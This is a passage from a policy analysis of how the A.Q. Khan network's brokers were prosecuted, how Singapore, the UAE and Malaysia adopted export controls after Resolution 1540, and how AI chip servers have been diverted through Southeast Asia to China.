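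According to Tahir, Lerch's job for Libya was to have the gas-handling system and pipework made in South Africa, where Wisser and Meyer took on the work. Switzerland could have claimed jurisdiction because Lerch lived there, but it extradited him to Germany after arresting him in 2004.

A German diplomat told Arms Control Today (*Germany Convicts Khan Associate*) that the relevant laws were those on treason, the Foreign Trade Act and the War Weapons Control Act. The War Weapons Control Act was the more serious of the two export laws and carried up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Lerch under both export laws, and the trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006. It collapsed after the court found that the government had withheld documents.

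Germany tried Lerch again in Stuttgart in 2008. In July he denied any role in Khan's activities, but in October he changed his plea as part of a deal. He admitted helping to design and produce the piping for a centrifuge plant in South Africa that was destined for Libya. The plant had never been in Germany, so prosecutors did not need to show that he had shipped it from there. According to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, the federal prosecutor said that Lerch had supplied "highly exclusive special knowledge" for €3.5 million.

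Prosecutors at Mannheim had alleged that he was paid $34 million, about seven times as much. The larger figure is close to the South African estimate of the equipment's value, so it may have been the price of the whole job.

The court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years and ordered him to pay the €3.5 million to the German state. He was unlikely to return to prison, because he had already spent 22 months in custody and the judge deducted a year from his sentence for the length of the proceedings. US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) reports that he would spend the remaining time on probation.

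Sigrid Hegmann, one of the prosecutors, told American diplomats that the prosecution had settled because foreign governments had not cooperated enough. Germany had sent 15 requests for assistance, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded properly. The United States and Britain had responded only in part or not at all. She considered South Africa's refusal the most damaging, because so much of the evidence was thought to be there.

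South Africa refused even though, according to a trade report quoted in BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*, it had told the IAEA in September 2007 that Lerch was a main actor in Libya's efforts. It was still prosecuting Geiges at that time and may have wanted to protect its own case. The German judge, who had less evidence, concluded that Lerch was not a leading player. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reports that the German prosecutor went further and said Lerch had not been a member of Khan's network at all. This may reflect the plea bargain as much as the facts.

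### Friedrich Tinner and his sons

Friedrich Tinner was a Swiss mechanical engineer who specialised in vacuum technology and valves. The Malaysian police said that he kept no stock of his own, had companies elsewhere in Europe make many of the goods and arranged deliveries to Libya through Dubai. His family's firms also made 1,382 valves for the enrichment plant and delivered some of them.

In December 2000 he digitised a diagram of a plant in which 5,832 centrifuges would enrich uranium to 90 per cent. South African prosecutors later said that Tradefin's system was meant for a plant with the same number of centrifuges. The two groups were therefore probably working from the same design, though neither had to send the other any goods.

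Albright and Rietz report that Friedrich Tinner had also sent goods to Iraq's illegal centrifuge programme in 1990, and that Jordan impounded them under the UN embargo. That information would have given the Swiss authorities good reason to watch his business long before Libya ordered its P2s.

Swiss law was better suited than most to prosecuting brokers. Under Article 34 of the War Material Act, anyone who promotes the manufacture of nuclear weapons faces up to ten years in prison, whether or not goods leave Switzerland. The article covers acts abroad if the offender is Swiss or lives in Switzerland, and if the act violates an international agreement that binds the country. The Tinners clearly met the first condition. The Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht) found the second less clear, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes duties on states rather than individuals, but it still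 convicted them.

Under Article 34, prosecutors still had to prove what a supplier knew or accepted as likely. Swissinfo reports that in a later case, a court acquitted an engineer who had developed a centrifuge control system for Marco Tinner. The engineer maintained that the system was for civilian use.

The CIA had recruited the family before the Swiss investigation began. The contract of 18 June 2003 was with a front company, Big Black River Technologies, and involved a payment of $1 million. Friedrich Tinner told the court that he had made the first contact himself, and his son Urs did not contradict him there. Media reports say that Urs had worked with the CIA since about 2000 or 2001.

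The Swiss charges covered conduct only up to the date of that contract. SCOPE's last recorded shipment left Malaysia two months later, so the charges did not include Urs Tinner's last months at the factory.

### The destruction of the Swiss evidence

Switzerland opened its criminal investigation in October 2004, after the IAEA gave it a list of suspects. American officials pressed the Swiss government to treat the Tinner family leniently and not to prosecute the CIA's agents for working secretly on Swiss soil. In August 2007 the government refused to let prosecutors pursue those political offences. That November it ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

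The Swiss government said it destroyed the files, which included construction plans for nuclear weapons, to keep them out of the wrong hands. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, found the destruction disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about the plans for 16 months before the government considered what risk they posed, and there was no concrete threat at that point. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a state entitled to have nuclear weapons, with continued access for Swiss investigators, but the government never considered this.

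The Swiss government had a reasonable argument for destroying the weapons designs. It had much less reason to destroy ordinary business records, but did so because officials had not separated them from the designs in time. It also expected the loss of evidence to end the prosecution. The justice ministry's response, *Fall Tinner* (EJPD, 2009), states the government's view that it acted within the law.

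The case survived because some copies of documents seized from the Tinners had escaped destruction. In December 2008 a prosecutor found the police's final report in an archive, with 39 folders of attachments that contained these copies, according to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation.

The court accepted the family's plea bargain in September 2012. Besides the 50 months for Urs, The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012) reports 41 months for Marco and a suspended 24-month sentence for their father. Albright and Rietz put Marco's sentence at 2.4 years, but say it matched the time he had already served. He was in custody from September 2005 to January 2009, so 41 months must be right.

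The judges regarded Friedrich as the ringleader, yet his sentence was the lightest, at

24 ÷ 120 months = 20 per cent

of the maximum. They considered the penalties too low but feared that a full trial would collapse, partly because so much evidence was gone. They gave the family little credit for helping the CIA, because the Tinners would not explain what they had contributed and the United States had given the court no legal assistance. The judges thought the family's main motives were money and fear.

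### Why so few brokers went to prison

By September 2007 only a few of about 40 people publicly identified as Khan's associates were in prison, according to Fitzpatrick, who had edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Most of the others had never faced trial, and some may not have known what they were supplying. Pakistan pardoned Khan after he confessed in 2004.

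The outcomes for the main brokers depended heavily on where they lived and which government had hold of them.

| Broker | Citizenship and base | Time in custody | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Sri Lankan; Dubai and Malaysia | About 4 years | Never charged |
| Peter Griffin | British; France and Dubai | None reported | Never prosecuted; son denied that they broke any law |
| Gotthard Lerch | German; Switzerland | About 2 years | Convicted after a plea bargain |
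| Friedrich Tinner | Swiss; Switzerland | 5 months | Convicted after a plea bargain |
| Marco Tinner | Swiss; Switzerland | 41 months | Convicted after a plea bargain |
| Urs Tinner | Swiss; Germany, then Switzerland, while in custody | 50 months | Convicted after a plea bargain |

Tahir spent almost as long in custody as Urs Tinner, although no court ever tried him. The three Tinners and Lerch could be convicted because their own countries had laws against helping a foreign weapons programme, but prosecutors still needed evidence from abroad to show what the men knew.

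A licence requirement for brokering would have made some of these cases easier to prosecute. Prosecutors could have charged a broker with arranging a sale of listed goods without a licence, which a contract or a few e-mails might have been enough to prove. They would not have had to show that he knew about Libya. To cover people like Griffin and Tahir, the requirement would have to apply to a country's residents and to its citizens abroad, as well as to deals arranged on its territory.

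Even under such a requirement, brokers could have applied for licences with the same false end uses that they gave to factories, and unlisted goods would still have needed a catch-all control. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his 2007 testimony to the US Congress, Albright said that suppliers could probably close this gap only by refusing to sell to trading companies at all, but he conceded that few would do so. Such a refusal would also have been very hard on Dubai and Singapore, where most trading companies do legitimate business.

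A new offence would not have helped either if governments preferred to watch the brokers rather than arrest them. One European businessman told Corera that he knew the authorities were monitoring every deal he made with Khan. Intelligence agencies had some good reasons to wait, since an early arrest might have exposed their sources and left the rest of the network intact. Albright and Rietz consider the CIA's recruitment of the Tinners a success, but its later efforts to protect them from prosecution a mistake. They think the United States should have told the family to cooperate with Swiss prosecutors from the start and plead guilty in return for lighter sentences.

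## Resolution 1540 and the laws Malaysia, the UAE and Singapore adopted

Switzerland and Germany could convict the network's brokers because both countries had laws against helping a foreign weapons programme. In 2003, Malaysia had no offence that covered SCOPE's exports, and the UAE had no comprehensive export-control law. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to have export controls but let each government decide what those controls should contain. Singapore already had a law by then, but the UAE took another three years to adopt one, and Malaysia took six.

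### How the resolution came about

The proposal for Resolution 1540 came before the public exposure of the Khan network. President Bush asked the UN General Assembly for a resolution against proliferation on 23 September 2003, eleven days before the *BBC China* reached Taranto. In February 2004, in the speech that described Tahir's role, he urged the Security Council to pass it quickly. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* gives two motives for the resolution, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the February revelations about Khan. The exposure of the network probably sped up the resolution and made it harder to oppose.

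Terrorism influenced the wording of Resolution 1540 more than Khan did. The text mentions terrorists repeatedly and never mentions Khan, Libya or Pakistan. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, writes that the resolution began as a counter-proliferation initiative and became a more focused code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. Even so, it "was not easily adopted", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. At an open debate six days before the vote, some governments objected that 15 states were making law for all the others. The meeting record of the UN Security Council (2004) shows 15 votes in favour, including one from Pakistan, which then held an elected seat.

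Resolution 1540 defines a "non-State actor" as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition covers more than terrorists, which matters here because Khan's known customers were all governments. It fits Tahir and the Tinners well. Khan is harder to classify, because he ran a state laboratory and it is still unclear how much his government knew. The paragraph on export controls applies however he is classified, since it covers proliferation in general.

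### What every state has to control

Paragraph 3(d) of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires "appropriate effective national export and trans-shipment controls" over goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It then lists what the controls must cover, and the Khan network had exploited gaps in nearly every area listed.

| Required control | Example from the Khan network |
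|---|---|
| Export | SCOPE's shipments of centrifuge parts from Malaysia |
| Transit and transshipment | The Turkish container that stayed on the *BBC China* during its stop in Italy |
| Re-export | Malaysian parts that left Dubai as "used machine parts" |
| Financing and transport | Tahir's payments to the Tinner family |
| End-user controls | False end-user certificates |
| Criminal or civil penalties | The lack of any charge against SCOPE |

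Brokering appears instead in paragraph 3(c), which requires border controls and law enforcement against "illicit trafficking and brokering", in line with each state's own legislation. If that legislation does not make any brokering illegal, the police have no law against it to enforce. The resolution also does not explicitly require governments to license or register brokers.

The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. The paragraph applies to "all States", with no exemption for small states or those without a nuclear industry. The Council recognised that some states lacked the laws, experience or money to comply, and it invited other states to help them.

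The duty applies to every state, but its standard is vague. Paragraph 3(d) uses the word "appropriate" three times, and the resolution never defines it or "effective". A country with one small port could reasonably decide that it needs only a short law and a few trained officers, but a government could also use the same wording to excuse doing very little.

A control list would have made the duty more precise, but Resolution 1540 only "calls upon" states to develop one "when necessary". The resolution applies to goods covered by international treaties and arrangements or on a national control list. These include centrifuge casings, which the NSG lists, but not the ordinary aluminium that SCOPE bought. The resolution does not require catch-all controls on unlisted goods.

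The Council also set up the 1540 Committee to examine what states had done. Governments had six months to send a first report. The committee can ask questions and arrange assistance, but it has no power to punish a state that passes a weak law.

### The NSG's rule on unlisted goods

A month later, at their plenary meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, the NSG's members agreed that their laws should require a licence for any item, listed or not, that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity.

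Neither Resolution 1540 nor the NSG's rule required Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE to adopt a catch-all control. The resolution bound every state but covered only goods on some list. The three countries were not members of the NSG, whose rule covered unlisted goods but applied only to members. All three adopted a catch-all control anyway, in different forms.

### The three laws

Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) lists 1 January 2003 as the date Singapore's act took effect, nine months before the seizure at Taranto. The UAE's Federal Law No. 13 followed in August 2007, according to *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007), a summary by the state news agency WAM. Malaysia's law came last, published in the government gazette on 10 June 2010 and enforced from 1 April 2011, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade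 Act (STA) 2010*.

The table measures each delay from February 2004, when the case became public. The Singapore column describes its act as it now stands, after amendments in 2007 and later, while the Malaysia column describes the law as Parliament first drafted it.

| | Singapore | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from exposure to law | In force 13 months earlier | 3 years 6 months | 6 years 4 months |
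| Listed goods | Permit for export, transshipment and transit | Permit for export and re-export; controls on transshipment | Permit for export, transshipment and transit |
| Brokering | Registration for some arms; permit for other goods if the broker knows or suspects a weapons use | Rules for deals between two foreign countries | Registration, tied to knowledge or suspicion of a weapons use |
| Unlisted goods | Permit if an official gives notice, or the trader knows or suspects a weapons use | Covered if the trader knows of a possible military use | 30 days' notice before export if the trader knows or has reason to believe in a weapons use |
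| Penalty for an individual | Up to 2 years, a fine, or both | About 1 year, a fine, or both | At least 5 years, a fine of at least RM5 million, or both; double if deliberate |

Accounts of the UAE's penalties differ. WAM gave a maximum of one year in prison and a fine of 1 million dirhams. *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, gives one year as the minimum prison term and 500,000 dirhams as the highest fine. The UAE amended the law in 2008, which may explain part of the difference.

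### Goods that only pass through

The rules for transit depend on paperwork as well as on the ship. In Singapore and Malaysia, cargo counts as transshipped only if it travels on a "through" bill of lading or a similar document. Singapore defines a through bill as one that covers a journey between two foreign places and names no local receiver. If SCOPE's parts had gone through Singapore as they went through Dubai, their departure would have been an ordinary export rather than a transshipment, because a local company received them and they left under new papers.

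Slides from the Government of Singapore (2025) show that Singapore keeps separate lists for transshipment and transit, so it can control fewer goods when they only change ships there than when a local company exports them. A smuggler who changes the papers in Singapore to hide the origin of the goods loses the benefit of these narrower controls.

Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* also addresses the free-zone problem by allowing officers to search premises in a free trade zone, whatever the separate law on those zones provides.

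The UAE's 2007 law was less clear because it came with few explanations. A leaked cable from the US Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009) describes a meeting at which Emirati officials went through the law with American export-control specialists. According to the cable, the officials said the law covered free zones and re-exports, but covered goods that stayed on board a ship only if there was already some suspicion of a breach of UN resolutions or another violation. A container that remained on its ship in Jebel Ali, as the Turkish one did at Taranto, would normally have been outside the law.

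The UAE closed this gap with *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation*, which replaced the 2007 law. It applies explicitly in free zones and requires a permit for listed goods in transit even if nobody unloads them. Applicants must also supply information about the route if the goods pass through more than one country. An official in Dubai could use this information to connect a factory in Malaysia with a customer in Libya if the trader applied for a permit and reported the route truthfully.

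### Brokers and proof of knowledge

Malaysia adopted the broadest law on brokers. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) covered anyone who negotiated, arranged or facilitated the purchase, financing, transport or supply of goods. It applied to people of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia. Had it been in force at the time, it could have covered Tahir in Dubai and Lerch in Switzerland, though Malaysian police would still have needed those countries' help to arrest them.

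But the offence of unregistered brokering, as drafted, seems to arise only if an official has warned the broker, or if the broker knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors would therefore still have to prove what a broker knew. A broker who had grounds for suspicion has a defence if he made all reasonable inquiries and their results satisfied him.

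Singapore requires some brokers to register regardless of what they know about the goods. However, the Government of Singapore's slides show that this requirement covers only five categories of its military list, such as ammunition, missiles and explosives, and no nuclear dual-use goods. Bikar Metal Asia sold aluminium for P2 motor housings in 2001. If it repeated that sale today and the metal went to Switzerland from another foreign country, the company would need a brokering permit only if it had received a warning, or knew or had grounds to suspect what the housings were for.

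The UAE's 2021 law is stricter on this point. A broker needs a permit for a deal in any listed goods if he knows, or has good grounds to suspect, that they will move from one country to another, even if he knows nothing about a weapons programme. Of the three states, the UAE has therefore come closest to a licence requirement that would have made Khan's brokers easier to prosecute.

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* limited the country's brokering controls to trade between two foreign countries and exempted people who provide only transport, finance, insurance or similar services. Singapore has nearly the same exemptions. Shipping firms and banks handle thousands of deals and can't examine all of them, but Resolution 1540 specifically requires controls on financing and transport. A state that exempts these businesses from its brokering rules therefore needs to cover them in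 another law.

### Unlisted goods and the trader who does not ask

Singapore's catch-all rule applies to a trader who knows of a weapons use or has "reasonable grounds to suspect" one. The trader has a defence if he made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers. SCOPE made no inquiries, so it could not have used that defence, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that there were grounds for suspicion.

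An official can also trigger the rule by notifying the trader. This is the most useful part of the power for a country with few nuclear specialists, because officials can turn a foreign government's warning into a legal order the same day. Malaysia's act has a similar provision, which originally covered only exports of unlisted goods. The 2017 amendment extended it to transit and transshipment, and Malaysia used it in 2025 to control AI chips.

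The English text of the UAE's 2021 law bans traders from moving goods they know are for a weapons programme, but oddly the ban covers only listed goods, which need a permit anyway. The authorities can seize unlisted goods if they have enough evidence to suspect their use or if the end user is on a sanctions list. An exporter of half-finished tubes may therefore not have to apply for a permit, although the authorities could still seize the tubes.

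### Comparing the penalties

Malaysia's original penalties look the most severe. A company that exported listed goods without a permit faced a fine of at least RM20 million if it acted deliberately, and at least RM10 million if it did not know it was breaking the law. SCOPE claimed ignorance, which would have halved its minimum fine but not cleared it.

In 2017 Parliament turned these minimum penalties into maximums. The explanatory statement cites "trade-facilitative law" as the reason. The amendment also made end-use statements optional unless the authority asks for one, and allowed officials to settle some offences for up to half the maximum fine if the public prosecutor agrees. *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (Strategic Trade Secretariat, MITI Malaysia, 2022) shows that the detailed rules for these settlements followed in 2022.

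These changes may not have weakened enforcement. Prosecutors could well have hesitated to charge a company over a missing form if conviction meant a fine of at least RM10 million. The amendment also gave enforcement powers to more agencies, including the Atomic Energy Licensing Board.

Singapore's fines are potentially larger because they depend on the value of the goods. A first offence carries up to S$100,000 or three times that value, whichever is greater. For an order the size of SCOPE's, worth about RM13 million, the maximum would be

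3 × 13 = RM39 million.

In the UAE, the highest fine for a company under the 2021 law is 2 million dirhams, or about US$545,000. At the exchange rate of SCOPE's contract, that is

545,000 × 3.8 ≈ RM2.1 million.

A company could treat this as a business expense. The UAE courts can also confiscate the goods and dissolve the company, but dissolution is a limited threat to a trader who can easily set up another company. Prison is a stronger deterrent for the people behind the company, especially foreigners, who also face deportation after serving their sentences.

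### Why each state acted

Singapore's act was already in force before the Khan scandal and Resolution 1540, so it cannot have been a response to either. It is more likely that Singapore acted because it was negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States at the time, signed in May 2003, and because it had a large re-export trade to protect after the attacks of 2001.

The UAE's reasons for adopting its law are better documented. *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne 2012), a paper by a former British customs official, identifies American pressure as the main driver until 2007. The Khan revelations, Resolution 1540 and UN sanctions on Iran added to that pressure. Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* also connects the law with American complaints about goods reaching Iran, and adds that Iran denounced the law almost immediately.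 The UAE also had commercial reasons not to restrict trade with Iran, which still took 17 per cent of its re-exports in 2010, by Dunne's figures.

The UAE gained a stronger reason to adopt strict export controls in 2008, when it decided to build nuclear power stations. It needed foreign suppliers, and they needed confidence that dual-use goods sent to the UAE would stay there. The government promised to follow the NSG's guidelines strictly when controlling nuclear exports, although the UAE was not a member. Dunne credits the nuclear power programme with most of the progress that followed.

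*Updates on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control* (2020), by the Strategic Trade Secretariat at MITI Malaysia, names Resolution 1540 as the international basis for Malaysia's law. But the resolution had bound Malaysia since 2004, so it cannot explain why the law came in 2010. Diplomacy is a better explanation. MDWiki's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* cites a report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that President Obama congratulated Prime Minister Najib Razak on his stance on weapons of mass destruction. The report appeared on 13 April 2010, during a nuclear security summit in Washington.

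The scandal may even have delayed the Malaysian law. Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, whose son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, was prime minister until April 2009. A strict new law would have drawn attention to his police's 2004 statement that SCOPE had done nothing illegal. There is no direct evidence that this influenced him, but Najib's government had less reason to worry about such attention.

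### The UAE law in practice

According to WAM, the UAE cabinet was to publish detailed regulations within a month. In September 2007 officials met American specialists at a workshop that Scoop's *Cablegate* describes, and some of the Emiratis were already helping to draft the regulations. In June 2009, however, the head of the Emirati delegation told the Americans that the regulations had yet to be drafted and that there was no licensing authority, which left traders with nowhere to apply for a permit.

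An executive office, with an initial staff of about 20, was supposed to fill the gap. Yet Dunne found in 2012 that the government had still not formally published the list of controlled goods that the law referred to. The 2021 law also took time to put into practice. ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls* dates its implementing regulations to 2024.

In one early prosecution, over a shipment of zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors, the court dismissed the case. The US Embassy cable reports that zirconium rods were controlled but the goods were a zirconium pipe, and that expert witnesses had confused the court by concentrating on harmless uses. The case was still under appeal in June 2009. The NSG's dual-use list largely avoids this problem by defining the metal by its low hafnium content, so the list can cover pipes as well as rods. The Malaysian regulator had faced a similar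 difficulty with SCOPE's parts, and a law alone did not give it the expertise to solve it.

The volume of shipments was another obstacle. One Emirati port screened about 1,000 shipments a day and picked out five to ten for a closer look, using intelligence, watch lists and customs codes. A Dubai police official suggested that exporting countries tell the UAE in advance when they licensed dual-use goods to pass through it. His proposal made sense because the exporting country had already examined the sale, and the UAE would otherwise have to find the shipment itself.

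Michael Jacobson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that after 2007 Iranian businessmen found it harder to get visas, business licences and banking in Dubai. He described these difficulties as signs of increased cooperation. They did not depend on catching anyone with a controlled item. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* also reports that the UAE stopped more suspicious cargo after adopting the law. Some of it came from China. The Emirati delegation said that Chinese intelligence had agreed to take certain shipments back, but the Americans worried that the exporters would send the goods again.

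Trade with Iran through Dubai has continued. Chambers' *Amid Shifting Geopolitical Priorities, US Sanctions Continue to Focus* cites an American advisory of April 2025 that described the UAE as known for hiding the Iranian origin of goods. In two settlements that summer, companies paid the US government $3.88 million and $1.45 million over sales to Iran that involved distributors in the UAE. The goods were industrial catalysts and audio electronics, so the cases are little evidence about nuclear procurement, but they show that a Dubai distributor can still pose as the customer for goods going to Iran.

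Malaysia also attracted Iranian buyers after Khan. American prosecutors accused an Iranian, Majid Kakavand, of using a company in Kuala Lumpur to buy electronics for Iranian military firms in the years before the 2010 act. France arrested him in 2009, but a French court refused to extradite him. Malaysia still had no comprehensive law it could use to stop the shipments.

### The complaint about paper laws

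Critics of universal duties argue that such duties produce laws nobody applies. The UAE in 2009 is a good example, because it had a law on transshipment and brokering but no office to issue permits. The 1540 Committee records each state's measures of this kind, drawing largely on national reports and published laws. A simple count of states with laws on transit or brokering would have included the UAE, even though its controls barely functioned.

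The complaint is right about the speed of change, but it underestimates how much a law allows authorities to do. Dunne reports that Emirati authorities increasingly found they could not act against suspicious trade without a law. Malaysia had the same problem with Tahir, whom it never charged. In the zirconium case, the UAE authorities could at least bring a charge. They lost the case, and learned that judges and prosecutors needed training and that the wording of the control list mattered.

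A country's laws also determine what its government can do with a foreign tip. South Africa could prosecute after the Americans told it about Tradefin, but the tip about SCOPE led to no charges in Malaysia.

Resolution 1540 can make a government pass a law, but it offers little reason to pay for inspectors, laboratories and trained judges. The UAE made faster progress when it wanted nuclear reactors and had to persuade other countries to supply them. Its officials had warned in 2007 that export controls would be harder for a trading nation than for a manufacturing one. They had a point, since the UAE had to check foreign-made goods that its own experts had rarely seen.

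## AI chips diverted through Singapore and Malaysia

In July 2025 the Malaysian government applied the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to AI chips. American companies design the most advanced of these chips, and most are made in Taiwan. Traders in Malaysia and Singapore can buy servers that contain them, and some have resold the servers to customers in China, which American export law is meant to prevent.

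### Which chips the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It defines the chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

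990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The main threshold for a data-centre chip is 4,800, and the H100's score is more than three times that. The American control list has one entry for the chips and another for the servers that contain them. A restricted chip stays under American law even when built into a foreign server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States therefore claims authority over a sale from a Singaporean company to a Malaysian one, even if no American takes part.

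Exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to China, including Hong Kong, and to other countries under an American arms embargo. Until November 2026 they did not generally need one for Singapore or Malaysia, unless they knew that the chips would go on to a restricted buyer. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. During the years covered by the criminal cases, a trader could therefore legally bring restricted chips into Singapore or Malaysia, and broke American law only by sending them on.

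BIS changed this on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence for restricted chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster). The rule also limits Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power, which lets them use chips over a network without importing any.

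### Licensed sales to China

There has also been a legal route to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began judging applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity American customers bought for domestic use, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived for testing.

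The United States approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But China restricted imports of the chip because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and had not yet been cleared to enter the mainland.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, she gave no reason. Sales of H200s and related chips to China had come to $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the number reported in Hong Kong, since

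2,400,000,000 ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip,

a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or the count may include chips that nobody had yet paid for.

Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the January policy, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive five days before the announcement. He had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) describes him as chief executive again on 1 December, after a resignation that lasted 11 days, so Nvidia's policy may change again. The January policy allows H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China.

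China objects to the American controls, although its own import restrictions kept out many of the chips that the United States had approved. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures after the November rule.

### How a diversion works

A diversion begins with a buyer in a country that the seller can easily supply. The buyer orders servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro. The manufacturer gets the chips from Nvidia and typically mounts eight in each server. Nvidia may never deal with the buyer. When the manufacturer asks who will use the servers, the buyer names itself or a related company.

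Once the servers arrive, the buyer or a freight company repacks them and ships them on, sometimes under a vague description. Dealers in China can then sell them to the final user. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

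The method is close to the one the Khan network used for SCOPE's centrifuge parts:

| Stage | Centrifuge parts, 2002–03 | AI servers, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer on the papers | A trading company in Dubai | A company in Singapore or elsewhere in Southeast Asia |
| Declared end user | None, only a story about the oil industry | The buyer or a related company |
| Maker | A Malaysian factory working from the network's drawings | An established manufacturer selling its normal product |
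| Onward shipment | "Used machine parts" in the factory's own boxes | "Computer components", or servers in unmarked boxes |
| Final user | Libya's enrichment programme | Chinese companies, universities and research institutes |

AI servers are much easier to identify than centrifuge parts because a server usually carries a model name and serial number that an officer can look up.

Identifying an AI server, however, does not show whether the shipment is legal. The same server may go to a bank in Kuala Lumpur or to a weapons laboratory in China, and nothing inside it indicates which. Officials therefore have to rely on what they can learn about the buyer. SCOPE's casings, by contrast, had almost no use outside a centrifuge, so the parts themselves were evidence of a secret enrichment plant.

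### The fraud charges in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia. Alan Wei was the chief executive of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean business, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. Li Ming was the controller of a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Singapore charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026 and four companies that July.

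Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Lim and Woon told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that the investigation began with an anonymous complaint. The investigation became public after American officials started looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained restricted chips through third countries.

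On 13 November 2026 Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies he helped to run, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. According to the police, the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 money-laundering charges, one for each transaction. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that he allegedly consented to offences by the companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

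No published account reports a verdict. Wei's lawyer has called the charges mistaken, and Shi's case returns to court on 4 January 2027. The police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which Wei allegedly bought with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

The charges rest on fraud rather than export law. Singapore's government has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does act against fraud. Prosecutors therefore need to show that someone lied to Dell about the end user, but not that a chip is on a Singaporean control list or that it reached China. If the lie was a crime, the servers were its proceeds, and a company that bought them from Aperia with good reason to know this may also be guilty.

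Malaysia might have brought a similar charge against Tahir in 2004, since SCOPE claimed that the network had deceived it. But fraud requires deceiving someone, which is much harder to argue if the manufacturer's staff know where the servers are going. It would also be hard to bring a fraud charge against a trader who buys servers openly, makes no promise about their use and sends them to China.

Singapore's home minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that he did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. His government had traced them only to Malaysia, much as the Malaysian police, using SCOPE's papers, had traced its shipments only to Dubai.

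### Why Singapore's bills exceed its deliveries

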